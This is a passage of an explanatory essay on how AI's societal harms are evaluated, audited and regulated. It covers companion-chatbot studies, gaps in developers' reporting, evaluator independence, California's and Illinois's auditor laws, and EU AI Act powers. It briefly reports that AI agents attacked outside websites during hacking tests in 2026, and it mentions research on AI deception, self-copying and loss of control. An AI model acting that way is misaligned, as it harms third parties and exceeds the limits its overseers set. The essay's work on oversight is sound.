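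Evaluators use surveys to estimate how many people an effect might reach. The AI Security Institute found that 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The 2,028 respondents later took part in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. The sample matched the census on basic characteristics, but people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may be unusually comfortable with it.

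Surveys can also measure trust, but not whether a system deserves it. In a survey reported by the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, 67% of respondents trusted chatbots for health information. Florence Enock, who led the research, says much more work is needed to find out when AI adds to human relationships and when it replaces them.

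A survey of the general public can reach people who are affected by AI but do not use it, whom logs and most experiments leave out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the number of people who do not use generative AI at 6.8 billion. It also cites an estimate by Unicef, the UN children's agency, that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had disclosed that someone turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Many of those children may never have used the software used to make the deepfakes.

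Surveys are much weaker evidence of cause. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes studying AI as public health researchers study pollution or diet, by recording who uses it, how much and for what. This is difficult because AI use rises with education. The paper reports that 73% of US adults who did not finish high school rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Better-educated people are also healthier on average, so a simple comparison would make AI look good for people's health even if it had no effect.

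Following the same people over time helps to identify harms, but it isn't enough to establish them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey, compared with the 89% who completed Kirk and colleagues' trial. The study corrected statistically for the missing people, but that correction depends on assumptions about why they left. Causation could also run the other way, if people whose friendships are failing turn to AI for company.

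A natural experiment avoids some of this by using an event, such as a technical failure, that changes people's exposure to AI for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. The AI Security Institute examined a Reddit community of more than two million people interested in AI companions. When Character.AI stopped working on 10 June, posts rose from an average of about 33 an hour to more than 30 times that rate. Many people described anxiety, low mood or restlessness.

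Users did not cause the failure, so the timing is good evidence that losing the service upset them. The posts cannot show how many users felt this way, because those who weren't upset had no reason to post. They also cannot show whether the service had made anyone worse off, since people can be upset at losing something that was good for them.

The institute says it studies impacts closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". In 2026 its blog mostly covered hacking, biology, misbehaving AI agents and the institute's own tools and partnerships, with only a few posts on how AI affects people. Some of its research measures exposure to possible harm rather than harm itself. For example, it classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents move money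 instead of just reading data.

### What evaluators publish

Reuel and colleagues measured how thoroughly evaluators report on AI's social impacts. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own models and other companies'.

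Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 if it contained nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. Reports could also earn credit on environmental impact and financial cost by giving details of hardware or resource use.

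Third parties averaged 2.64 to developers' 0.77, and they scored higher on all seven subjects. Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the reports. They searched for third-party work on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers and some public leaderboards. A third-party paper on bias was in the sample because it covered bias, whereas a developer's report scored 0 on every subject it left out. The comparison is fair evidence that the public learns more from third parties, but weaker evidence that third parties are more conscientious.

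Developers also differed greatly from each other. The table gives average scores for six of them.

| Developer | Bias | Environmental cost | Labelling and moderation work | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
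| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8%) mentioned the work of labelling data and moderating content. Outsiders had published almost nothing on it either.

Reporting on environmental impact and bias became less detailed over time. The average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. For bias, it fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. These averages are unsteady because some quarters included only a few models, but individual companies showed a similar decline. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

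To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad. A third said that companies care more about offensive output because it threatens their reputation. Sensitive content was also the subject that reports covered best. According to one interviewee, evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

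Other interviewees gave more sympathetic reasons, saying that they lacked staff and knew of no good test for several subjects. This explanation is reasonable for privacy and working conditions, where methods are poor, but much less convincing for environmental impact, which developers used to publish. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common any of these motives is, and few people from outside Europe and North America agreed to take part.

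The scores reward detail, not quality, so the actuaries' comparison of hospital programs might have scored well for describing its method clearly. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on society, such as inequality, loss of trust and the concentration of power, because these depend on how people use a model. For example, they counted tests for bias in a model's output, but not research into whether that bias leads to discrimination. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven subjects without having studied any harm to society.

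### What only developers know

Outsiders can test a model's answers for bias by asking it questions, but Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can report with authority on where its training data came from, how much computing power the training used, what it cost, and how many people in which countries labelled the data. Even developers can lack the information they need to work out the emissions from training, which depend on where the electricity came from. One interviewee complained that some suppliers of computing power won't reveal the zip codes of their data centres.

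Developers also control most of the evidence about how people use their products, including conversation logs and comparisons between versions. The Center for Humane Technology thinks companies are almost certainly analysing their users' welfare internally. But they don't publish the data or detailed methods, so nobody else can check the results or compare companies.

Opening developers' files would still not be enough to measure many societal harms. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the program's predictions, but they also needed information from hospitals about how ill the patients were. Similarly, a chatbot company doesn't know which of its users later lost a job or stopped seeing friends. Employers, schools and public agencies may hold such facts, and an evaluator would have to link them to records of AI use without exposing people's private lives. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating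 the uncharted* (2025) acknowledges a lack of reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI and with what effects.

### Is testing models the same as understanding society?

An evaluation is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. It lacks construct validity if it measures the wrong thing, as when the actuaries tested predictions of cost although hospitals cared about need. It lacks external validity if it measures the right thing in conditions too unlike real life, as when a model persuades people in an experiment who would never otherwise have had the conversation.

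Skill in testing models does not protect against either. The researchers who found the bias in the hospital program worked in public health, emergency medicine, health policy and economics. They knew that sick people do not all receive the care they need, so they did not accept cost as a measure of illness. They also needed technical skill to train their own versions of the program and confirm the cause of the bias. Rauh and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators do not need to invent new methods for studying the wider effects of generative AI, because economists, psychologists and ethnographers already have them.

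Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluation to become a science, and see medicine and transport as examples to follow. They conclude from those fields that tests should predict what happens in real use, that evaluators should keep revising them, and that permanent institutions should support the work. For example, reports of medical devices that worked poorly for patients of particular races led the US Food and Drug Administration to issue guidance on whom manufacturers should include in trials. An AI developer might similarly learn that users misunderstand AI-generated code that passes every test, and start testing whether people can read it.

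Car safety shows that evaluators may have to revise their aims as well as their instruments. The industry first blamed accidents on drivers. Regulators later began to ask how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe they extended the question to pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers could measure each of these things, but they could not determine from engineering alone that a pedestrian's injuries should count against a car.

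Evaluators could make model tests more useful by establishing through experiments which behaviours affect people, then testing new models for those behaviours. Kirk and colleagues took a step towards this. They had an AI grade 100 models on how much they tried to form relationships with users, and found that scores had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They also placed the models on the warmth scale from their trial, where the typical model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from the unaltered Llama 3.1 to the warmest version. Developers can use this scale to make a rough estimate of how a new model might affect people without running another month-long trial, though the estimate assumes that warmth has the same effect in every model.

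The comparison with medicine has limits because a drug stays the same after its trial and treats a few known conditions, whereas companies replace their models every few months and people use them for almost anything. When Kirk and colleagues published their results, the model they had tested was more than a year old. Their approach partly avoids this problem because they studied a trait that newer models share.

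Good evaluation is also expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one large set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of processing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. These benchmarks tested only the models on their own, which is the level of evaluation furthest from effects on society.

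## Can specialist evaluators be independent of the companies they assess?

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine more than the public version of a product. The developer can refuse, set conditions, or invite someone else next time. An evaluator is independent to the extent that its findings would be the same if the developer had no such power. That depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may see, and who decides what is published.

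### How companies arrange outside evaluation

Most outside assessments need no permission because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Global Witness, for example, placed advertisements on Facebook. These evaluators can publish what they like, but they often cannot establish the cause of what they find. When a developer grants deeper access, it typically negotiates a separate contract with each evaluator, and outsiders rarely see the terms. The developer then has considerable influence over when the evaluation happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

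Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who has written several bills on AI, says evaluators have told her that they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). She asks what evaluators leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

The remark is second-hand and doesn't show that any evaluator has changed a finding. But evaluators had little to gain by admitting to such caution, and the pressure can affect an assessment without anyone lying. An evaluator might choose the milder of two defensible wordings, or not pursue a suspicion that falls slightly outside the contract.

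Letting a company choose its evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a fault that a competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. A company that hires one evaluator and must publish the report has a 30% chance of a clean result. If it can hire three who work independently and publish only the report it likes best, its chance of a clean result rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

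Payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend financially on the companies they evaluate. They may also struggle to replace a lost client. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says demand for independent assessment is lower than its value justifies.

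Some evaluators depend less on their relationships with developers. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at the AI safety organisation Redwood agrees that the tension is concerning, but says that Redwood mostly avoids it. Losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Such an evaluator can risk annoying a developer, though it may still lose access to evidence that only the developer holds.

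Evaluators can avoid relying on the company they assess by getting evidence from somebody else, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used a hospital's records. This works when a deployer keeps good data and is willing to share it, but nobody outside a chatbot company holds a comparable set of conversations.

Developers also use outside assessors for different purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, an assessor may use a different method to test a developer's conclusions about safety. Others supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, which the forum describes as less about evaluating safety claims. Both kinds of work are useful, but when a company says only that outsiders tested its model, readers can't tell whether anyone checked its conclusions.

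Anthropic has proposed legal terms that would give evaluators more freedom. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the terms, which would require a developer to show the evaluator its unredacted risk report, provide its most capable models and answer reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims and an opinion on whether the developer had removed too much from the public version of the report. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely, including for the developer's conduct during the review.

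These terms would make it much harder for a developer to hide an unwelcome finding. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and might not invite a harsh one back. Anthropic also suggests using government money or a pooled fund, which would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developer.

### The case for professional auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes turning these private arrangements into a profession. It notes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Publishing more information would not close the gap, because some details are legitimately confidential and many require expertise to interpret. For example, a company that published its defences against model theft would help thieves. Other industries deal with this by letting auditors examine confidential material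 and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer security. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny of AI wouldn't inevitably expose trade secrets, but it doesn't show that AI auditors would know what to look for.

The proposal covers "frontier" systems, which it defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions about safety, because a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous in a badly run organisation.

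Four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word and considers risks across the company.
- At level 3 the auditor takes even less on trust, but such audits are not yet feasible.
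- At level 4, which is not feasible yet either, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit at either level may not catch a company determined to deceive its auditors. Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as models and their users change, so the paper proposes that each finding lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold.

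Several of its safeguards address the pressures that Bauer-Kahan described. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for favourable terms. People moving between auditing and industry would face a waiting period. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, although the company could correct factual errors before publication. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

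Accounting is an uncomfortable precedent, because companies pay for the audits of their own accounts. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud that its auditor failed to stop. The United States then set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval.

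An auditor who can lose the right to practise has a reason to resist pressure from a client. But that threat works only if the supervisor can recognise a bad audit, which is easier in accounting, where the profession has had generations to agree on what sound accounts look like. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if companies adopted its recommendations. The paper would have auditors disclose this kind of interest, though it is not a reason to dismiss the argument.

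### Independent auditors can still ask the wrong question

American Airlines began using a computer program to help book flights in the 1960s, and in the 1980s extended it to other airlines. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an audit then found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. American's president did not deny this to Congress, and argued that favoring its own flights was the competitive reason for building the system. An auditor who checked only whether the program did what its owner intended would have passed it.

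The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed system of third-party assessment could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Outside assessment therefore needs the right scope and purpose as well as independence.

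The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Even a perfectly independent auditor would face these difficulties. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges part of the problem, warning that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

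The center cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI-powered hiring tools as an example of a law that went wrong. In the center's judgement, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Yet hiring is relatively easy to audit, because employers know whom they interviewed and the four-fifths rule gives auditors a simple comparison to make. A law requiring audits of a general-purpose chatbot will need even more careful drafting.

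The scope of a hiring audit also matters statistically. One employer may have too few applicants to reveal a gap that is obvious across all the employers who use the same hiring tool. If a law had auditors examine employers one at a time, hundreds of honest, independent audits could therefore miss the tool's bias.

Outside testing of advanced AI already covered a narrow range of risks when it was new. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that outside evaluators who worked with the leading developers seemed to look only at extreme risks. Most of the six organisations they listed studied dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception by AI, or AI that copies itself. These evaluators paid little attention to damage to economies, political systems and human rights, although the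 companies' own ethics and safety teams appeared to consider a broader range of risks.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* proposes that developers should mainly test what their models can do, while outsiders study the effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were suspicious of this division. They thought people might see it as an attempt to free developers from responsibility for those effects, and they wanted outside evaluation at every level. They proposed an international consortium of developers and evaluators that would set priorities and decide who should carry out each evaluation. A company could then not simply pick a friendly evaluator, but developers could still influence the consortium's priorities because they would be members.

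### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about who may assess AI, neither of which requires any company to have its AI assessed.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes these as AI auditors that a state body, the Government Operations Agency, designates as experts in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. Applicants must explain their qualifications and proposed methods.

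A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary and flexible, and under the statute nobody has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

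Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the company a report on what it examined, what it found and how the company could fix any problems. The report must also disclose any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the register or refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report violations.

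The law forbids auditors to assess their own work or to audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable fee does not count as one. An auditor cannot assign someone to the audit who has held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may seek or negotiate a job there while taking part in the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that rule. An auditor who hopes to work for the company can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends, and might be tempted to make a good impression during it.

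Illinois went further in July 2026. Its new law requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The table compares the law's terms with California's laws and the two proposals. The Illinois terms are as the Assembly committee described them while the bill awaited the governor's signature.

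| | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Anthropic's proposal | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Proposes incentives such as government purchasing rules | Yes, for developers the law covers | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | No |
| Who chooses and pays? | Standard terms to prevent shopping around; new ways of paying | Developer chooses; government or pooled funding suggested | Developer hires the auditor | Company may pay, but the fee cannot depend on a verification organisation's findings |
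| What can the auditor see? | Confidential material, according to the level of assurance | Unredacted risk report and most capable models | Everything reasonably necessary | No right of access; auditor must disclose gaps |
| Who can read the results? | Public gets a summary or redacted version; board gets the full report | Evaluator publishes its own review | Developer publishes a summary; state officials can see the report | Company gets the report; no duty to publish |

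California's rules would help a customer or a court determine whether an auditor is competent and honest. They would do much less to reduce the pressure on the auditor to please the company, which could still choose the auditor, pay it, limit what it sees and keep its report private.

#### Who supported and opposed them

The non-profit Fathom sponsored SB 813, and a number of AI safety groups backed it. The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network supported both bills, and so did OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law obliges OpenAI to do anything, so supporting them placed little burden on the company, but it also urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements nationwide.

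The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-person commission to set AI standards. The Chamber said that no seven people could know enough about every field in which companies use AI, from medicine to finance. The final law relies on working groups instead of a commission, which answers much of that objection.

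In a joint letter on AB 1405, the chamber and three technology associations said the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked adequate standards and resources. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how. On that view, the two laws prepare for later mandates. The industry's criticism was fair in 2025, but it becomes a weaker reason to oppose compulsory audits once the state has the register and standards the industry said were missing.

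### Do the laws reach societal harms?

A covered AI audit covers a societal harm only where state law already requires a company to address it. If the law requires an employer to guard against discrimination, for example, an auditor could check whether the employer has suitable controls, but this would not establish how many interviews applicants lost. A covered audit would not look for a loss of variety in people's writing, because that breaks no law.

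Verification organisations can assess a wider range of harms. SB 813 refers to "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without limiting them to catastrophes or breaches of the law, so an organisation could assess effects on equality or elections if a client asked it to. The earlier version would have encouraged such assessments by requiring the commission's advanced standards to take account of a system's foreseeable uses and the populations it affects, but the final law omits this requirement. The law's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, whereas the agency need consult labour, consumer and civic groups only "as appropriate". Most assessments under the two laws will probably concern compliance and safety.

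California lawmakers removed compulsory audits from several 2025 bills on harms closer to ordinary people's experience, including one on bias in health-care AI and two on companion chatbots. When the Assembly committee wrote in July 2026, the legislature was still considering two newer bills that would require annual independent audits of companion chatbots, and another that would require audits of tools that make or influence consequential decisions about people. The Illinois law, by contrast, concerns catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes "emergent social phenomena" among its four categories of risk, but its examples are addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which can harm many individuals without damaging an interest that society shares, such as equal treatment.

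### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators are under pressure partly because they have to ask the company for access each time. One remedy is to embed them in the company, so that they work there continuously instead of visiting before a release. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter on embedded evaluation in September 2026. Lost Coast Outpost describes it as a call for standards for independent evaluators, and reports that the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at developers of the most powerful systems.

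Embedding evaluators in a company is attractive because they could follow models through training and see those that the company uses only internally, whereas visiting evaluators see only the model that the company provides. Some harm happens before release. In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' ability to hack, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent evaluation.

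Embedding evaluators in a company could also help with harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence. Without them, the developer would be investigating itself. An evaluator with access to the company's conversation records could look for signs of dependence and report them to someone outside the company. The evaluator still could not see what happened to people who never used the product, such as the friends whom a user of an AI companion no longer visits.

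But working inside a company can also make an evaluator less independent. People who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions and hesitate to embarrass them. A rule that lets evaluators stay would not be enough to keep them independent if the company could choose them or decide what they published. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk, but they would leave just as they had learned how a company worked.

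*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The summary's main points don't address whether evaluators should work on the companies' premises. Either way, testing during training would require much deeper access than most evaluators have now.

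The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Compulsory testing would strengthen evaluators' position, because a company could no longer respond to criticism by going without an evaluator. It could still hire a more lenient one, unless the legislation also gave someone else the choice of evaluator or made it hard to replace one who had reported a problem.

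## What can regulators do that evaluators cannot, and where do they fall short?

A regulator with the power to demand information can legally require a company to provide what an evaluator could only request. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission some documents after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

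### Powers that evaluators lack

Compulsory disclosure matters most where companies hold nearly all the evidence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that people are debating AI's harms "in a data vacuum". Nobody outside the companies knows how many people use chatbots to diagnose themselves, for example, or how often the answers are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to report how often each type of harmful output occurs, how they define it, and whether their safeguards work, and they want lawmakers to require these reports if companies refuse.

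A company could write such a report from a random sample of conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, as Anthropic found for Claude, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 77 such conversations, give or take 17. Software can pick out the conversations about medicine or law, but an expert would still have to decide whether the advice was wrong.

Regulators can also combine records from companies that would not share them with each other. An employer with 500 applicants from each group had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the gap between interview rates of 12% and 9%. If a regulator pooled the records of four such employers, all using the same tool with the same gap, the chance would rise to about 87%. With ten employers, it would exceed 99%.

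Anyone can compare two groups' selection rates, but only a public authority can give a threshold such as the four-fifths rule legal force and punish employers who ignore it. Regulators can also impose large fines on AI developers. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet.

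A regulator can act when no individual has a claim. Courts usually require a claimant who has suffered harm, but a regulator whose mandate covers elections can investigate a threat to an election without finding a voter who can prove that a chatbot changed her mind.

### Lessons from environmental law

European lawmakers faced a similar difficulty with pollution, so they stopped relying only on lawsuits by injured people. Smuha argues they should do the same for AI and takes three proposals from environmental law.

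Smuha's first proposal is an impact assessment on which the public can comment. Under environmental law, an authority must have a project's environmental effects assessed before approving it if those effects are likely to be significant, and people may comment whether or not the project threatens them personally. Smuha imagines a public office that is considering using AI in its decisions. Before designing or buying the system, the office would publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and invite comments. Once the system was running, the office would have it evaluated regularly and publish at least the results.

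She also proposes independent public monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes information on the state of the environment, which most citizens and many officials could not work out for themselves. A similar body could track AI's effects on equality or the rule of law over many years, including the combined effects of many systems.

Smuha also proposes procedural rights that anyone could use without proving personal harm. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, lets people obtain environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on decisions, and go to court if an authority ignores these rights. Smuha would give people similar rights over AI in the public sector. She is more tentative about private companies, which have legitimate secrets, but thinks the rights might extend to services such as social media that have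 become part of public life.

#### Does the analogy hold without a unit of measurement?

Regulators can measure soot in micrograms per cubic metre of air, so they can set a limit, add up the emissions of several factories and tell each one how much to cut. Few of AI's societal harms have a comparable measure. Discrimination in hiring can at least be measured as a ratio of selection rates. Loss of variety in stories can be measured with a similarity score, but the score depends on the software that computes it, and nobody has established how much variety a culture can lose without harm.

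Smuha acknowledges that AI's societal harms are harder to measure than oil spills. She suggests breaking abstract interests into concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, which scores countries on how well their legal systems work. Such an index could warn of harm, but it would be a poor basis for setting a limit on any one company. If a government dismissed its senior judges in the same year that its benefits office bought an AI system, the country's score would fall, and the index could not separate the two causes. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each part.

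But most of what Smuha proposes doesn't need a unit of measurement. Environmental impact assessments cover landscape and cultural heritage, which have no agreed unit either. A right to see a document or comment on a plan requires no measurement. The analogy therefore supports disclosure, public comment and monitoring much better than it supports numerical limits like those on emissions.

The analogy with environmental assessment also fits less well because AI changes quickly. Planners assess a motorway once, before construction, whereas a chatbot company may replace its model several times a year. An assessment would have to focus on the service and how people use it, rather than on a particular model, or it would soon be out of date. Smuha says that she did not examine where the environmental mechanisms fall short.

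Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed another approach in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. She objected that Canada's proposed AI law, like the EU's, would have companies assess whether their products could harm individuals. Such assessments don't address how a market changes once many AI agents trade in it. She wanted every regulator to study how AI affects its ability to do its job, such as keeping financial markets reliable or preventing companies from colluding. This partly avoids the problem of units, because a financial regulator already measures the state of its markets. Her proposal doesn't help with interests that no regulator protects, such as cultural variety.

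### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The effect on the market may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

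Those last words would cover societal harm in Smuha's sense, but the reference to high-impact capabilities narrows the definition. A hiring tool that is not a general-purpose model falls outside it, however many applicants it affects. It is unclear whether the definition covers the loss of variety in people's writing. Models as old as GPT-3 already produced less varied ideas than people, so a developer could argue the risk is not specific to the most capable models.

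The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, gives most weight to four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four and adds threats to fundamental rights. The Code treats manipulation as a strategic attempt to distort beliefs or behaviour, so flattery the company didn't intend may not count. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to choose which ones.

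The developer makes the first assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model, and decides by its own written criteria whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can then check the work. Christoph describes its powers as three steps of increasing force:

1. It can demand documents and information, such as test results and summaries of training data.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
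3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market.

The AI Office can appoint evaluators, who then don't need the company's invitation and have no contract with it to lose. If the Office uses this power, it removes much of the pressure on outside evaluators.

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications or target job advertisements. These rules should therefore cover systems like the one that hid mechanics' jobs from women on Facebook. Developers were due to start complying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The postponed rules deal with harms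 that victims seldom notice. Lawmakers moved faster against a harm with identifiable victims. The same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The final Act meets one of Smuha's objections to the 2021 draft, which gave citizens and campaign groups no right to complain to the authorities. Anyone can now use an online tool to report a suspected breach by a system that the AI Office supervises, even if the breach hasn't harmed them. But the report must allege a breach of the Act, so someone who thinks a lawful system is making society less equal has no grounds to file one. The Act also creates no direct counterpart to the European Environment Agency.

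### The Digital Services Act

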